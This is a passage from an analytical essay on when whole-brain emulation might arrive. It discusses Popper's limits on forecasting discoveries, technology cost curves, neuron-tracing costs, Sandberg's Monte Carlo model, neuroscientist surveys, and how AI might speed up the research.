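Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. To explain, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub for the first time, which amounts to inventing the wheel, so the invention is no longer in the future.

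Deutsch takes up Popper's idea in *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls a conclusion about the future a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if it claims to know what nobody can know yet. He points out that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power or the internet, so they had no view on how likely either was. Any forecast they made for the coming century left out much of what shaped it.

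The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper held most scientific predictions to be conditional, of the form "if one thing happens, another will follow." He thought scientists could turn these into long-range forecasts only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system meets those conditions, so astronomers can predict eclipses many years ahead, but scientific research does not meet them.

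### Forecasting a discovery without knowing its content

We can foresee a discovery in outline without being able to make it. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television although they had no idea how to build a set.

The Mises Wire essay makes a more basic objection, that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so naturally we don't have it. The essay compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know all the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, logic alone doesn't show that the future holds discoveries we can't foresee, and we expect them because there have been so many in the past.

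The objection refutes the claim that forecasting a discovery is logically impossible. MacIntyre's wheel is also an unusual case, because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it. Emulation is more like television, because people described it when nearly all the work remained to be done. So someone can predict, without contradiction, that people will one day emulate a human brain.

Predicting the date is harder. Suppose emulation needs just one more discovery. If researchers have a 5 per cent chance of making it in any given year, they have an even chance of making it within 14 years. If the yearly chance is 2 per cent, even odds take about 34 years, and if it is 0.5 per cent, about 138 years. Three forecasters who held these views would all agree that the discovery is coming. To choose between them, we would have to know roughly what researchers are looking for and how hard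 it is to find. Part of Popper's argument still holds, because people can foresee that a discovery will come but usually need to know something about its content to say when.

### Scaling up a known method and finding an unknown one

Forecasting is easier when people already have a method and only need to scale it up, as with the electron microscopes that image brain tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest ones, running continuously, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. For a human brain, they cite an estimate of about 30,000 microscopes running for a decade. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the number at about 50,000. The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two because researchers know what the microscopes would have to do.

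Scale also makes the checking difficult. Reviewers who corrected neurons in a sample of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million working years. Schons reports that PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing program from Google, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would still leave nearly two million working years, but a planner can see how much further the software has to improve.

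Nobody can make a similar calculation for working out how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, because there is no known procedure for doing it. More microscopes would supply more data for finding one, but until it is found, forecasters have no price or speed to extrapolate.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's *Technology Review* and finds that the magazine's forecasts did poorly. It proposes watching components that improve steadily over decades, such as lasers and computer chips. That is sensible advice for forecasting microscopes, but it is less useful for emulation as a whole, because nobody has a complete list of the components.

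Extrapolating a steady trend can give a date for something that will never happen. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once has doubled about every five years since the 1950s, and recently faster. At the old pace, it would grow from today's million or so to the 86 billion in a human brain in roughly 80 years. But Zanichelli and colleagues describe recording every neuron in a human brain as "permanently out of reach", because the trade-off between seeing single cells and covering the whole brain appears to be fundamental. Popper warned against this mistake when he distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which may stop or reverse when the conditions behind them change.

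### What cost curves can forecast

Trends are still useful, and economists have measured how reliable they are. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected cost records for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with each record covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws of progress by hindcasting, which means fitting a curve to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next.

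Two of the laws, Moore's and Wright's, did about equally well. Moore's law, in its general form, states that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law states that cost depends on how many units have ever been produced, because people learn by making things. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually also grows exponentially. Switching between them does little to protect a forecaster from error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law gives a large error, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

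If the cost of brain mapping falls simply because time passes, people can wait for a cheap human map. But if it falls because people map brains, predicting when a human map will be cheap partly means predicting how many maps somebody will pay for.

The errors grow with the length of the forecast. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was 4 times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030.

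A later study explains why. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk. Each year it moves by a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version, the typical squared error of a forecast (in the logarithm of cost) is

**K² × (τ + τ²/m)**

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of years of past data. The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks. The second comes from having measured the trend imperfectly, and it dominates in long forecasts because a small mistake in the slope adds up every year.

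Farmer and Lafond tested a simple formula for forecast errors on more than 6,000 hindcasts. The actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they corrected for this, the formula fitted well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Using 33 years of solar prices, they estimated about a 5 per cent chance of solar panels costing as much in 2030 as in 2013.

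This result is impressive, but it concerns technologies that people were already making and selling. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, that showed no statistically significant improvement, because they wanted to study progress. Commercial nuclear power and practical solar panels both appeared in the late 1950s, so by 1960 both were known to be possible. By 2013 the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times as expensive.

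No cost curve exists for whole-brain emulation, because nobody has made one. The nearest thing is a curve for one of its ingredients.

### The price of tracing a neuron

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that tracing and checking the neurons for the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron therefore fell by a factor of about 165 in 39 years, halving every 5.3 years on average.

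To map a human brain for $1 billion, people would have to trace each neuron for a little over one cent. Getting there from $100 takes about 13 more halvings. If the pace stays the same, this will take

**13.1 × 5.3 ≈ 69 years.**

Small changes in the assumptions move the date by decades:

| Assumption | Halvings needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost halves every 5.3 years, as before | 13.1 | 69 |
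| Same pace, but each neuron needs ten times more data | 16.4 | 87 |
| Cost halves every 2.5 years | 13.1 | 33 |
| Cost halves every 5.3 years, and the budget is $100 billion | 6.4 | 34 |

The second row assumes that ten times as much data costs ten times as much, which adds about 18 years. The date also depends on how much people are willing to spend, as the last row shows. A budget 100 times larger brings the date of the map forward by about as much as doubling the pace of progress.

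The trend itself is uncertain because it rests on very few projects. For a rough estimate of the uncertainty, suppose that the cost of neuron tracing fluctuates as much as that of a typical technology in Farmer and Lafond's list that improves at the same rate. With 39 years of history, their corrected formula gives about a two-in-three chance that the cost in 69 years will be within a factor of ten of the forecast, or between $100 million and $10 billion for the "$1 billion" map. This probably understates the uncertainty, because it applies the method far beyond 20 years and assumes that the trend continues.

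The neuron is also a poor unit of measurement. Nagy and colleagues accepted only technologies whose unit kept the same function over the years, but the neurons of a worm, a fish and a mammal differ greatly in size and shape. Schons reports that people need 20 to 30 minutes to proofread a fruit fly neuron, and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In rodents, proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Starting from $1,000 instead of $100 adds 18 years, as does needing ten times more data.

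Other ways of estimating today's price give very different answers. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* takes a 2023 plan for mapping a mouse brain, scales it up by brain volume, and gets $20 trillion to $59 trillion for a human brain. Schons assumes that software will soon do nearly all the proofreading and gets about $100 billion for the first human map. At the old pace of progress, the price would take nearly fifty years to fall from $59 trillion to $100 billion.

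New methods could also make costs fall faster than the past trend. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would mean halving the price every nine months. That is not absurd, since the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest improver in Farmer and Lafond's list, halved about every ten months. But the projection relies on inventions such as PATHFINDER and the protein "barcodes" that label each neuron in its own colour, rather than on extending the past trend. If those inventions don't work as hoped, the past trend may be a better guide.

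Even a perfect forecast of the tracing cost would tell us only when a wiring diagram will be cheap, because price data cannot show which data an emulation needs. If wiring is enough, the first row of the table may be about right. If modellers also have to know which proteins each synapse contains, they need a different cost curve, for a product that nobody yet sells. Schons mentions that a neuron model might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. Whether it does depends on scale separation.

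### Hidden bottlenecks

An emulation needs many technologies at once, and most forecasts follow only some of them. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warns that the others may include bottlenecks, which are slowly developing technologies that would delay everything else. Bottlenecks can be hard to spot, but he argues that people could often identify them in advance from a detailed description of the whole network of technologies, even with rough forecasts for each one.

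Brain mapping provides an example. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people proofread the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Someone who had followed only the progress of microscopes might have missed most of the cost.

Computing power, by contrast, was available early but made little difference. According to Schons, a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a worm has. A forecast based on computing power alone would have predicted a simple worm emulation by 1990, but modellers still need data on how the worm's neurons behave.

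The project is finished only when the last requirement arrives. If the requirements are independent, the chance of having all of them by year t is the product of the separate chances:

**P(all by t) = P₁(t) × P₂(t) × … × Pₙ(t)**

Suppose that emulation needs a complete map of the brain, a way to infer how neurons behave from that map, and a large enough computer, and that each independently has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The chance of having all three by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so emulation is seven times as likely to miss that date as to meet it. People who hear "2050" from a specialist in each area may still conclude that emulation is due around then.

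How late the last requirement is likely to be met depends on how widely the possible dates for each one are spread. If each requirement is equally likely to be met at any time between 2030 and 2070, the average date for each is 2050, but the chance of having all three does not reach 50% until 2062. With ten such requirements, it does not reach 50% until 2067. A forecaster who leaves out a requirement will therefore tend to give too early a date, even if the forecasts for all the others are right.

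In practice the requirements are not independent. Better AI or more money for neuroscience would speed up several of them. If all three in the example depended entirely on the same cause, they would arrive together, and the chance of having them all by 2050 would be 50 per cent. The actual chance is probably between 12.5 and 50 per cent.

A requirement may also have several possible routes, and then only the first to succeed matters. Proofreading might become cheap because tracing software improves, or because barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. If two independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of working by 2050, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one will. With two such routes to each of the three requirements, the chance of meeting all three rises to 42 per cent, from 12.5 per cent with one route each. A requirement that depends on a single technology is therefore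 more worrying than a long list of requirements that each have several routes.

Bottlenecks also limit how much a breakthrough in one area can help. Schons expects AI to speed up parts of the process enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across all of it, because much of the work is handling tissue at speeds set by chemistry and physics. Suppose a project needs 20 years of software and analysis, followed by 10 years of preparing and imaging tissue. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the project takes 12 years instead of 30. Making the first part a thousand times faster would save less than two years more. But AI might find a quicker way to prepare tissue, or show that modellers need less of it, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

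### What a forecaster can responsibly say

Forecasts are still useful, because people who fund research have to decide what to pay for with or without an estimated date. But a forecast should nearly always give a range rather than a single year. Farmer and Lafond warn that point forecasts can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously. On the assumptions in the table, a cheap wiring diagram of a human brain is between 33 and 87 years away, and the range should be wider because other assumptions are also reasonable.

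A forecaster can also name the condition that a date depends on, as Sandberg did with "if it ever arrives". Better still, the forecaster can count from an event instead of from today. Schons gives a date for human emulation only on the condition that somebody first emulates a brain of fewer than a million neurons. If that success comes ten years late, readers know to move the later date too. Popper thought that most scientific predictions are conditional in this way, so his argument is not an objection to them.

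Finally, forecasters can say in advance which results would change their minds. A good test is the price of tracing a neuron in 2030. It will be about $52 if the old pace continues from $100 in 2025, $25 if the price halves every 2.5 years, and $1 if the most hopeful projection is right. These prices are far enough apart that by then people should know which row of the table to take seriously, provided they compare neurons of similar size. For larger brains, a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

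A different and more important milestone would be to answer the questions that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says researchers should settle in small animals before they attempt a mammal, including which structures are essential and how much a model improves with more data. Suppose a team used only images of a fly's tissue to predict how its neurons would respond to stimulation, and recordings the team had not seen confirmed the predictions. Modellers would then know which data to collect, at least for flies. They could price those data, track the price from year to year, and begin to estimate a date, as people now do for solar panels.

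## What dates do researchers give today, and what do those dates rest on?

The dates researchers give for the first human emulation that are most often quoted run from the late 2040s to 2125, though nobody can yet say what it would cost to collect the data an emulation needs. Forecasters disagree about how fast the science will move, but a good part of the spread comes from their different assumptions and different definitions of an emulation.

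### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg's 2014 forecast is the easiest one to take apart, because he lists the assumptions behind it. It is a Monte Carlo model, which means that a computer draws each uncertain quantity at random, works out what would follow, and repeats this many times. Each run is one imaginary future, and it goes like this:

1. **Level of detail.** The program picks how fine the emulation has to be. The draws centre on roughly level 5 of the 2008 roadmap's scale, the electrical state inside each neuron, and typically vary by about one level either way. The level fixes how much computing power the emulation needs.
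2. **Budget.** Somebody spends between $1 million and $1 billion on the computer. A budget between $1 million and $10 million comes up as often as one between $100 million and $1 billion.
3. **Computing trend.** The program fits an S-shaped curve to past data on computing power per dollar. The curve rises steeply and then levels off. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing power, if that year ever comes.
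4. **Scanning.** Serious research starts at some point in the next 30 years. Scanning a whole brain then takes about ten more years, give or take ten, because Sandberg sees it as an engineering project like the sequencing of the human genome.
5. **Neuroscience.** Work on turning a scan into a running model starts at the same time. Sandberg finds this the hardest part to estimate, so he gives it three times as much spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

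An emulation needs the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience, so it arrives with the last of them:

**arrival year = the latest of (hardware, scanning, neuroscience)**

In a made-up example run, research starts in 2030, scanning works by 2042, computers are good enough by 2058, and scientists learn to interpret the scan in 2065. Emulation arrives in 2065, when the last of these requirements is met, so a faster microscope would not have made it arrive sooner.

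Sandberg simulated 100,000 of these futures. Among those in which emulation arrived, it came before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent.

The hundred thousand runs contain no information about brains beyond the guesses that went into them. Sandberg acknowledges this and tells readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt". The median would be almost the same after a million runs, but changing a single guess can move it by decades.

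One such guess is the level of detail an emulation needs. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues still regarded the computing power needed to emulate a human brain as uncertain by a factor of 10¹⁵, because nobody knows which level is enough. That factor is about 50 doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, getting from the low end of the range to the high end would take about a century.

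The computing trend is even less certain. The model's 90 per cent range for computing power per dollar in 2100 spans a factor of more than 10³⁷. At the top of that range, one dollar would buy more than 10⁵² operations per second. By the physical limit Sandberg cites for a computer that uses atoms as bits, such a machine would weigh trillions of kilograms. These unrealistic runs probably have little effect on the median, since even with very fast computers, emulation still has to wait for the neuroscience.

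Scanning is probably a bigger obstacle than the model suggests. The model's budget covers only the computer, so a run never fails because of the cost of a scan, and scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8 per cent of runs. Estimates of the cost of mapping a human brain at today's prices range from billions to trillions of dollars.

### From 50 per cent to 40, and then lower

In 20 per cent of Sandberg's runs, emulation never arrives, because computing power levels off too early. The median of 2064 excludes those runs, and including them lowers the chance of emulation before 2064 from 50 per cent to 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5).

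The model also leaves out the chance that emulation is infeasible for some other reason, which Sandberg says "cannot be estimated". Including it gives

**P(emulation before 2064) = 0.8 × 0.5 × P(feasible) = 40% × P(feasible)**

Here P(feasible) covers every possible barrier except a lack of computing power. If we give it a made-up value of 60 per cent, the chance of emulation before 2064 is 24 per cent. The same value gave 30 per cent in the earlier example of the two-factor formula, because there it also covered computing power.

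Counting the failed runs also moves the date by which the chance of success reaches 50 per cent, from 2064 to about 2072 if we interpolate between the published percentiles. If P(feasible) is below 62.5 per cent, there is no such date, because the chance of success then never reaches 50 per cent.

"Cannot be estimated" seems too strong to me as a reason for leaving the factor out. The model includes a guess for how long the neuroscience will take, which nobody can calculate either. Leaving the factor out also has the same effect on the result as setting it to 100 per cent, and readers easily forget that it is missing. Mandelbaum, for instance, quotes the 2064 figure without the condition "if it ever arrives".

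Robin Hanson kept the condition when he discussed an earlier version of the model in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*. He objected to its S-shaped curve, in which the cost of computing fell to a permanent floor by about 2040. In many runs, that floor was too high for anyone ever to afford an emulation. Hanson found it very implausible that proteins in a womb would forever remain a cheaper way to make a mind than factory-built machines. He also pointed out that a fixed maximum budget implies that economic growth will stop.

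The later version of Sandberg's paper gives results for three treatments of the computing trend, with everything else in the model unchanged:

| Computing trend | Runs that never succeed | Median year, if it arrives | Middle half of arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, newer data | 20% | 2064 | 2053–2080 |
| S-shaped curve, older data | 51% | 2059 | 2047–2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | None | 2115 | 2101–2129 |

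Among runs that achieve emulation, the median date is earlier with the older data than with the newer data, but more than half of the runs on the older data fail. Counting every run, the chance of emulation before 2059 is about 25 per cent on the older data, compared with roughly 31 per cent on the newer data. The median can move earlier partly because slow runs fail and drop out of the count, so it can do so even when emulation becomes less likely.

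The last row shows the results without the floor that Hanson disliked. Computers then always become good enough eventually, but the median date is half a century later, because a steady exponential follows the slower long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000.

Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 per cent of the runs in the main version, so these choices strongly affect the result. They matter less in practice if a fairly coarse model is enough. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use. A mid-range case would cost about $40,000 an hour, or $350 million a year, which is within Sandberg's budget range. The chips are about a thousandth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The memo assumes model neurons with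 five compartments each, and if emulation needs protein chemistry, the necessary hardware is still a long way off.

If enough hardware already existed, the date would depend mostly on the neuroscience. Sandberg doubts that anyone can forecast progress on interpreting scans, because forecasters would need to know which past projects it resembles, and they will learn that too late to use it. He adds that in that case success might come suddenly, after a long period in which outsiders saw no progress. If hardware were the last requirement, people would get more warning, because emulations of small animals would work years before computers could run a human one.

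### What neuroscientists expect

Sandberg had only his own guesses about the neuroscience. Ten years later, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists for theirs. They emailed two groups between August and October 2024. Answers came from 33 researchers who had published on how the brain stores memories (12.1 per cent of those emailed) and 279 people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience (7.3 per cent). About 230 people finished the whole survey.

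The survey defined an emulation as a digital version of a brain that replicates the brain's internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from the original. Respondents imagined a perfectly preserved animal brain and a detailed map of its structure. They then estimated the chance that somebody could, in theory, use these to build an emulation that accurately reproduces the animal's long-term memory behaviour.

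The median answer was 40 per cent if scientists had recorded activity only from other members of the species. It rose to 62 per cent if they also had detailed recordings from the cells of that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings to stay out of reach for mammals, so 40 per cent is the more relevant figure for a human emulation. It is probably the closest we have to an expert estimate of P(feasible) for copying an individual.

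The respondents also gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that somebody would have emulated at least one member of a species. These were the median answers:

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The columns show how unsure a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed with each other. The survey also offered only twelve answers. The only one between 2095 and 2150 was 2125, so a respondent who chose it might have meant any year from about 2110 to 2137.

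One of the twelve answers was "Never", so in principle the neuroscientists' dates allow for the possibility that emulation is infeasible, while Sandberg's date does not. Comparing their 2125 with his 2064 therefore exaggerates how much they differ about the speed of research.

However, the respondents probably did not allow for the chance that emulation is infeasible. The median respondent was 90 per cent confident of a human emulation by 2200, but the median chance that an emulation is possible even in theory was at most 62 per cent. Nobody can consistently think an event more likely to happen than to be possible. Many respondents probably relaxed the definition when they gave dates, or assumed that emulation is feasible. The two medians could instead reflect a split between optimistic and doubtful respondents. There is some evidence of a split in the answers to a related question, about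 whether scientists could decode any memories from a preserved brain, which clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. But even the higher cluster is below 90 per cent.

If they did assume that, their answers need the same correction as Sandberg's. A 50 per cent chance by 2125 becomes 31 per cent if P(feasible) is 62 per cent, and 20 per cent if it is 40 per cent.

The survey also bears on which data an emulation needs. About 70 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Yet a majority also thought that reading a memory from a static brain would require measuring the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible because a synapse's strength may depend on molecules that a wiring diagram doesn't show. But if the majority is right about the molecules,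 a forecast of when wiring diagrams will be cheap omits the molecular measurements that an emulation would also need.

Because so few people answered, those who find the topic exciting could be overrepresented. The invitation reduced this risk by mentioning only the neuroscience of memory, and it offered $20 or $75 for taking part. Two of the three authors also work in biostasis, the preservation of people after death in the hope of reviving them. In their comments, some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation" or asked what "emulation" meant. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or modelling made no significant difference to whether people thought memories could be decoded from a preserved brain, which suggests that nobody has special knowledge of the answer.

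The choice of whom to ask may matter more. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people who work in the field how likely it is that emulation will ever be technically able to revive people preserved by 2025. This was a harder question than the one the neuroscientists answered, because they were imagining perfect preservation, whereas these people's brains had often deteriorated before preservation. The practitioners' average estimate was still 62 per cent, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that people who choose to work in biostasis are likely to be more optimistic about it than other scientists.

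### Dates from people who build the models

The most hopeful recent dates come from Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation. In 2023 he thought the idea absurd. He now thinks that an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a young zebrafish's, could exist in three to eight years (between 2029 and 2034). He bases this on dozens of conversations with experts and on technological trends, and expects it to take about $100 million. For comparison, the project that filmed a zebrafish's brain and is now mapping its wiring has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

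If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The mouse emulation could take ten years longer, and the human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Most of that range is later than Sandberg's median. Either emulation could also cost ten times as much.

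Schons doesn't attach a probability to any of these dates. "By the late 2040s" describes what he thinks could happen if things go well, so it isn't comparable to a median estimate. His budget also assumes a good deal of progress. He allows tens of billions of dollars for the entire emulation, but estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage.

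In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published a news article that put emulating a human brain "a few decades away". According to the article, scientists now believe it is "a matter of when, not if". In the two-factor formula, that belief sets P(feasible) at 100 per cent. It is also hard to reconcile with the neuroscientists' survey, in which the median respondent doubted that an emulation was possible, even in theory, without recordings from the brain being emulated.

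The article repeats the estimate of three to eight years for the fly and the zebrafish. It summarises the 2025 report, whose authors include a researcher at the institute, and it quotes Schons. The report, the essay and the article therefore give one group's estimate, rather than three independent ones.

The gap between this group and the surveyed neuroscientists is already wide for small animals. The median neuroscientist expected an emulation of a worm, which has about 300 neurons, in 2045. Schons thinks an emulation of a fly, which has 140,000, could come more than ten years earlier. He skips the worm because its bending body makes its neurons unusually hard to record. Still, a good fly emulation by 2034 would suggest that the survey's dates are too late.

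### What would count as success?

Forecast dates for artificial intelligence can depend heavily on how the target is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires people to put the machines to work, but it is hard to explain a 69-year difference by that alone. Slight changes in the wording of a single question also moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

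Nobody has run that experiment for emulation, but the published dates clearly have different targets:

| Source | What counts as success | Date | What the date takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | A one-to-one model of a human brain, running in real time | Even odds before 2064 | Emulation is feasible, and computers become good enough |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | A copy whose behaviour nobody can tell from the original's | Even odds by 2125 | Officially nothing, since "Never" was an option |
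| Schons | A generic human brain in a virtual body | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Somebody first emulates a small brain and pays for the rest |
| Allen Institute | A model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a brain | "A few decades" | Emulation is feasible |

The most important difference between the two dates is that Schons's is for a generic brain and the survey's is for a particular one. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, and describes copying a whole identity as a further, more speculative step. The survey asked about a copy that behaves just like the brain it came from. Both dates could therefore be right, with a generic human brain emulated in 2049 and a convincing copy of one person made in 2125.

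Forecasters also seldom say how long an emulation has to keep working. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates brain processes by speed, and the slower a process is, the less researchers know about it. A neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. Synapses become briefly stronger or weaker over a few seconds, and change more lastingly over minutes or hours. Over days and weeks, some synapses disappear and new ones grow.

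In machine-learning terms, a model that leaves out the slow changes has "frozen weights". It might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a new memory. The memo argues that most published forecasts are for this kind of model. That is not quite fair to Schons, who lists plasticity among the things any emulation must include, though the 2025 report's estimates of computing power leave out long-term plasticity.

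The slow changes may also be harder to get right. People who have lost a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, so the fast processes seem robust. Learning is more delicate. Sedatives such as benzodiazepines interfere with forming new memories, antidepressants alter emotional responses, and lack of sleep makes it harder to retain what one has learned. According to the memo, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would therefore probably start out recognisable and then drift, like a person who has taken a strong drug for years. A drug changes many things at once, so it is an imperfect model of a small error in an equation. But the inference seems reasonable, and it implies that an emulation that passed every test in its first hour could still fail within its first month.

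Slow changes are also hard to study, because the microscopes that can resolve every synapse need dead tissue, so researchers can look only once.

### If AI does most of the thinking

All the dates so far more or less assume that people will do the research. AI could bring the dates forward, and several sources have considered by how much.

Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 50 per cent chance that a "digital mind", a computer system with subjective experience, would exist by 2050, and a 20 per cent chance that one would exist by 2030. These dates are for digital minds of any kind, not brain emulations specifically. Asked which kind would come first, the median respondent gave machine learning systems 50 per cent and brain simulations only 15 per cent, although the group rated brain simulations as the most likely kind to be conscious in principle.

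The 15 per cent also doesn't give the chance of a brain simulation by any date, since a simulation could arrive second. In their comments, some respondents expected emulation only in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Some thought that AI could speed emulation up, which would make the date of emulation depend on the date of AGI.

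*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* works through this case in the most detail. Its author expects emulation to take decades without AGI, and then asks how long it would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Designing experiments, writing software and proofreading maps would no longer hold anyone up, but cells and chemicals would be no faster than before. Three steps remain, mostly one after another:

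| Step | Months | Why it stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3–12 | Each batch of neurons grown in a dish needs one to three months to mature |
| Testing the method on mice | 2–4 | Every mistake means another scan and another comparison with real behaviour |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives a total of about 6 months if nearly everything works the first time, and describes more than 12 months as more realistic.

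By the memo's estimate, scanning a human brain in one year would still take about 16,000 microscopes, of a design that combines two techniques nobody has yet put together. Finishing in two to four months would take 48,000 to 96,000 of them, which would have to be built during the earlier steps. The memo's equipment budget is about $10 billion.

The first step is the least certain. Researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Examining a neuron destroys it, so each one gives only one measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The memo does not settle how many are needed. Simulating the molecules could replace some of these experiments, but today a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. Better algorithms might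 lower that cost, and AI may well be good at finding them.

The memo may also allow too little time for testing. Checking that an emulated mouse learns and ages like a real one over six months means observing a real mouse for six months, however intelligent the observer is. The memo acknowledges that long-term behaviour is especially hard to validate, and adds that careful researchers might want to test the method on monkeys before they destroy a human brain to scan it.

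The memo's author doubts that a very capable AI could find a better method altogether, such as scanning a living brain without cutting it up. The scanner would have to resolve details about 15 nanometres across throughout 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue, but light scatters in deep tissue and MRI signals become too weak at small scales. It would also have to get petabytes of data out of the brain without damaging it, and no known physical channel could carry that much. These reasons are stronger than the ones Auguste Comte had for his mistaken belief that nobody would ever learn what stars are made of. Like his, though, they apply only to known methods, and the author admits to not having searched hard for others.

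The memo's estimates are rough, and its author made many of them with the help of the AI model Claude. The memo also has to assume that emulation is feasible at a fairly coarse level of detail. It supposes that about a hundred bits are enough to describe a synapse. If they are not, the scan has to collect more data, and every later figure grows as well.

Schons is more cautious about AI. Besides the slow handling of tissue, he points to hands-on skills that take years to acquire. The memo's author says they basically agree, though their dates look very different. Schons seems to have in mind AI that helps a small field with a limited budget, while the memo's author imagines AI that replaces all the intellectual labour, plus $10 billion for machines. If AGI arrives within five to ten years, as the memo's author guesses, a human emulation would be technically possible in the 2030s, a decade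 or more before Schons's optimistic date.

### How close is AI to doing this research?

The surveys are already somewhat out of date on this point, since the neuroscientists answered in 2024 and the digital-minds group in early 2025. AI systems have since begun to do a good deal of original work in mathematics and programming, and forecasters have moved their dates for AGI earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and notes that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. It also suggests watching for AI that completes several weeks of software work on its own, or that automates more than half of AI research. Either development would be a reason to revise an emulation date that assumes slow progress in AI.

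This progress makes it more plausible that thinking will stop being the bottleneck. It is weaker evidence about the remaining steps, because a computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, while a test on cultured neurons takes months. In brain research, the clearest gain so far has been in tracing neurons with software such as PATHFINDER, which works on existing data.

AI should therefore bring forward the date of a fly emulation more reliably than the date of a human one. Researchers have already mapped the fly's wiring, they can test a model's predictions on living flies within days, and much of the remaining work is fitting models to data. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, and most of the measurements have yet to be made.

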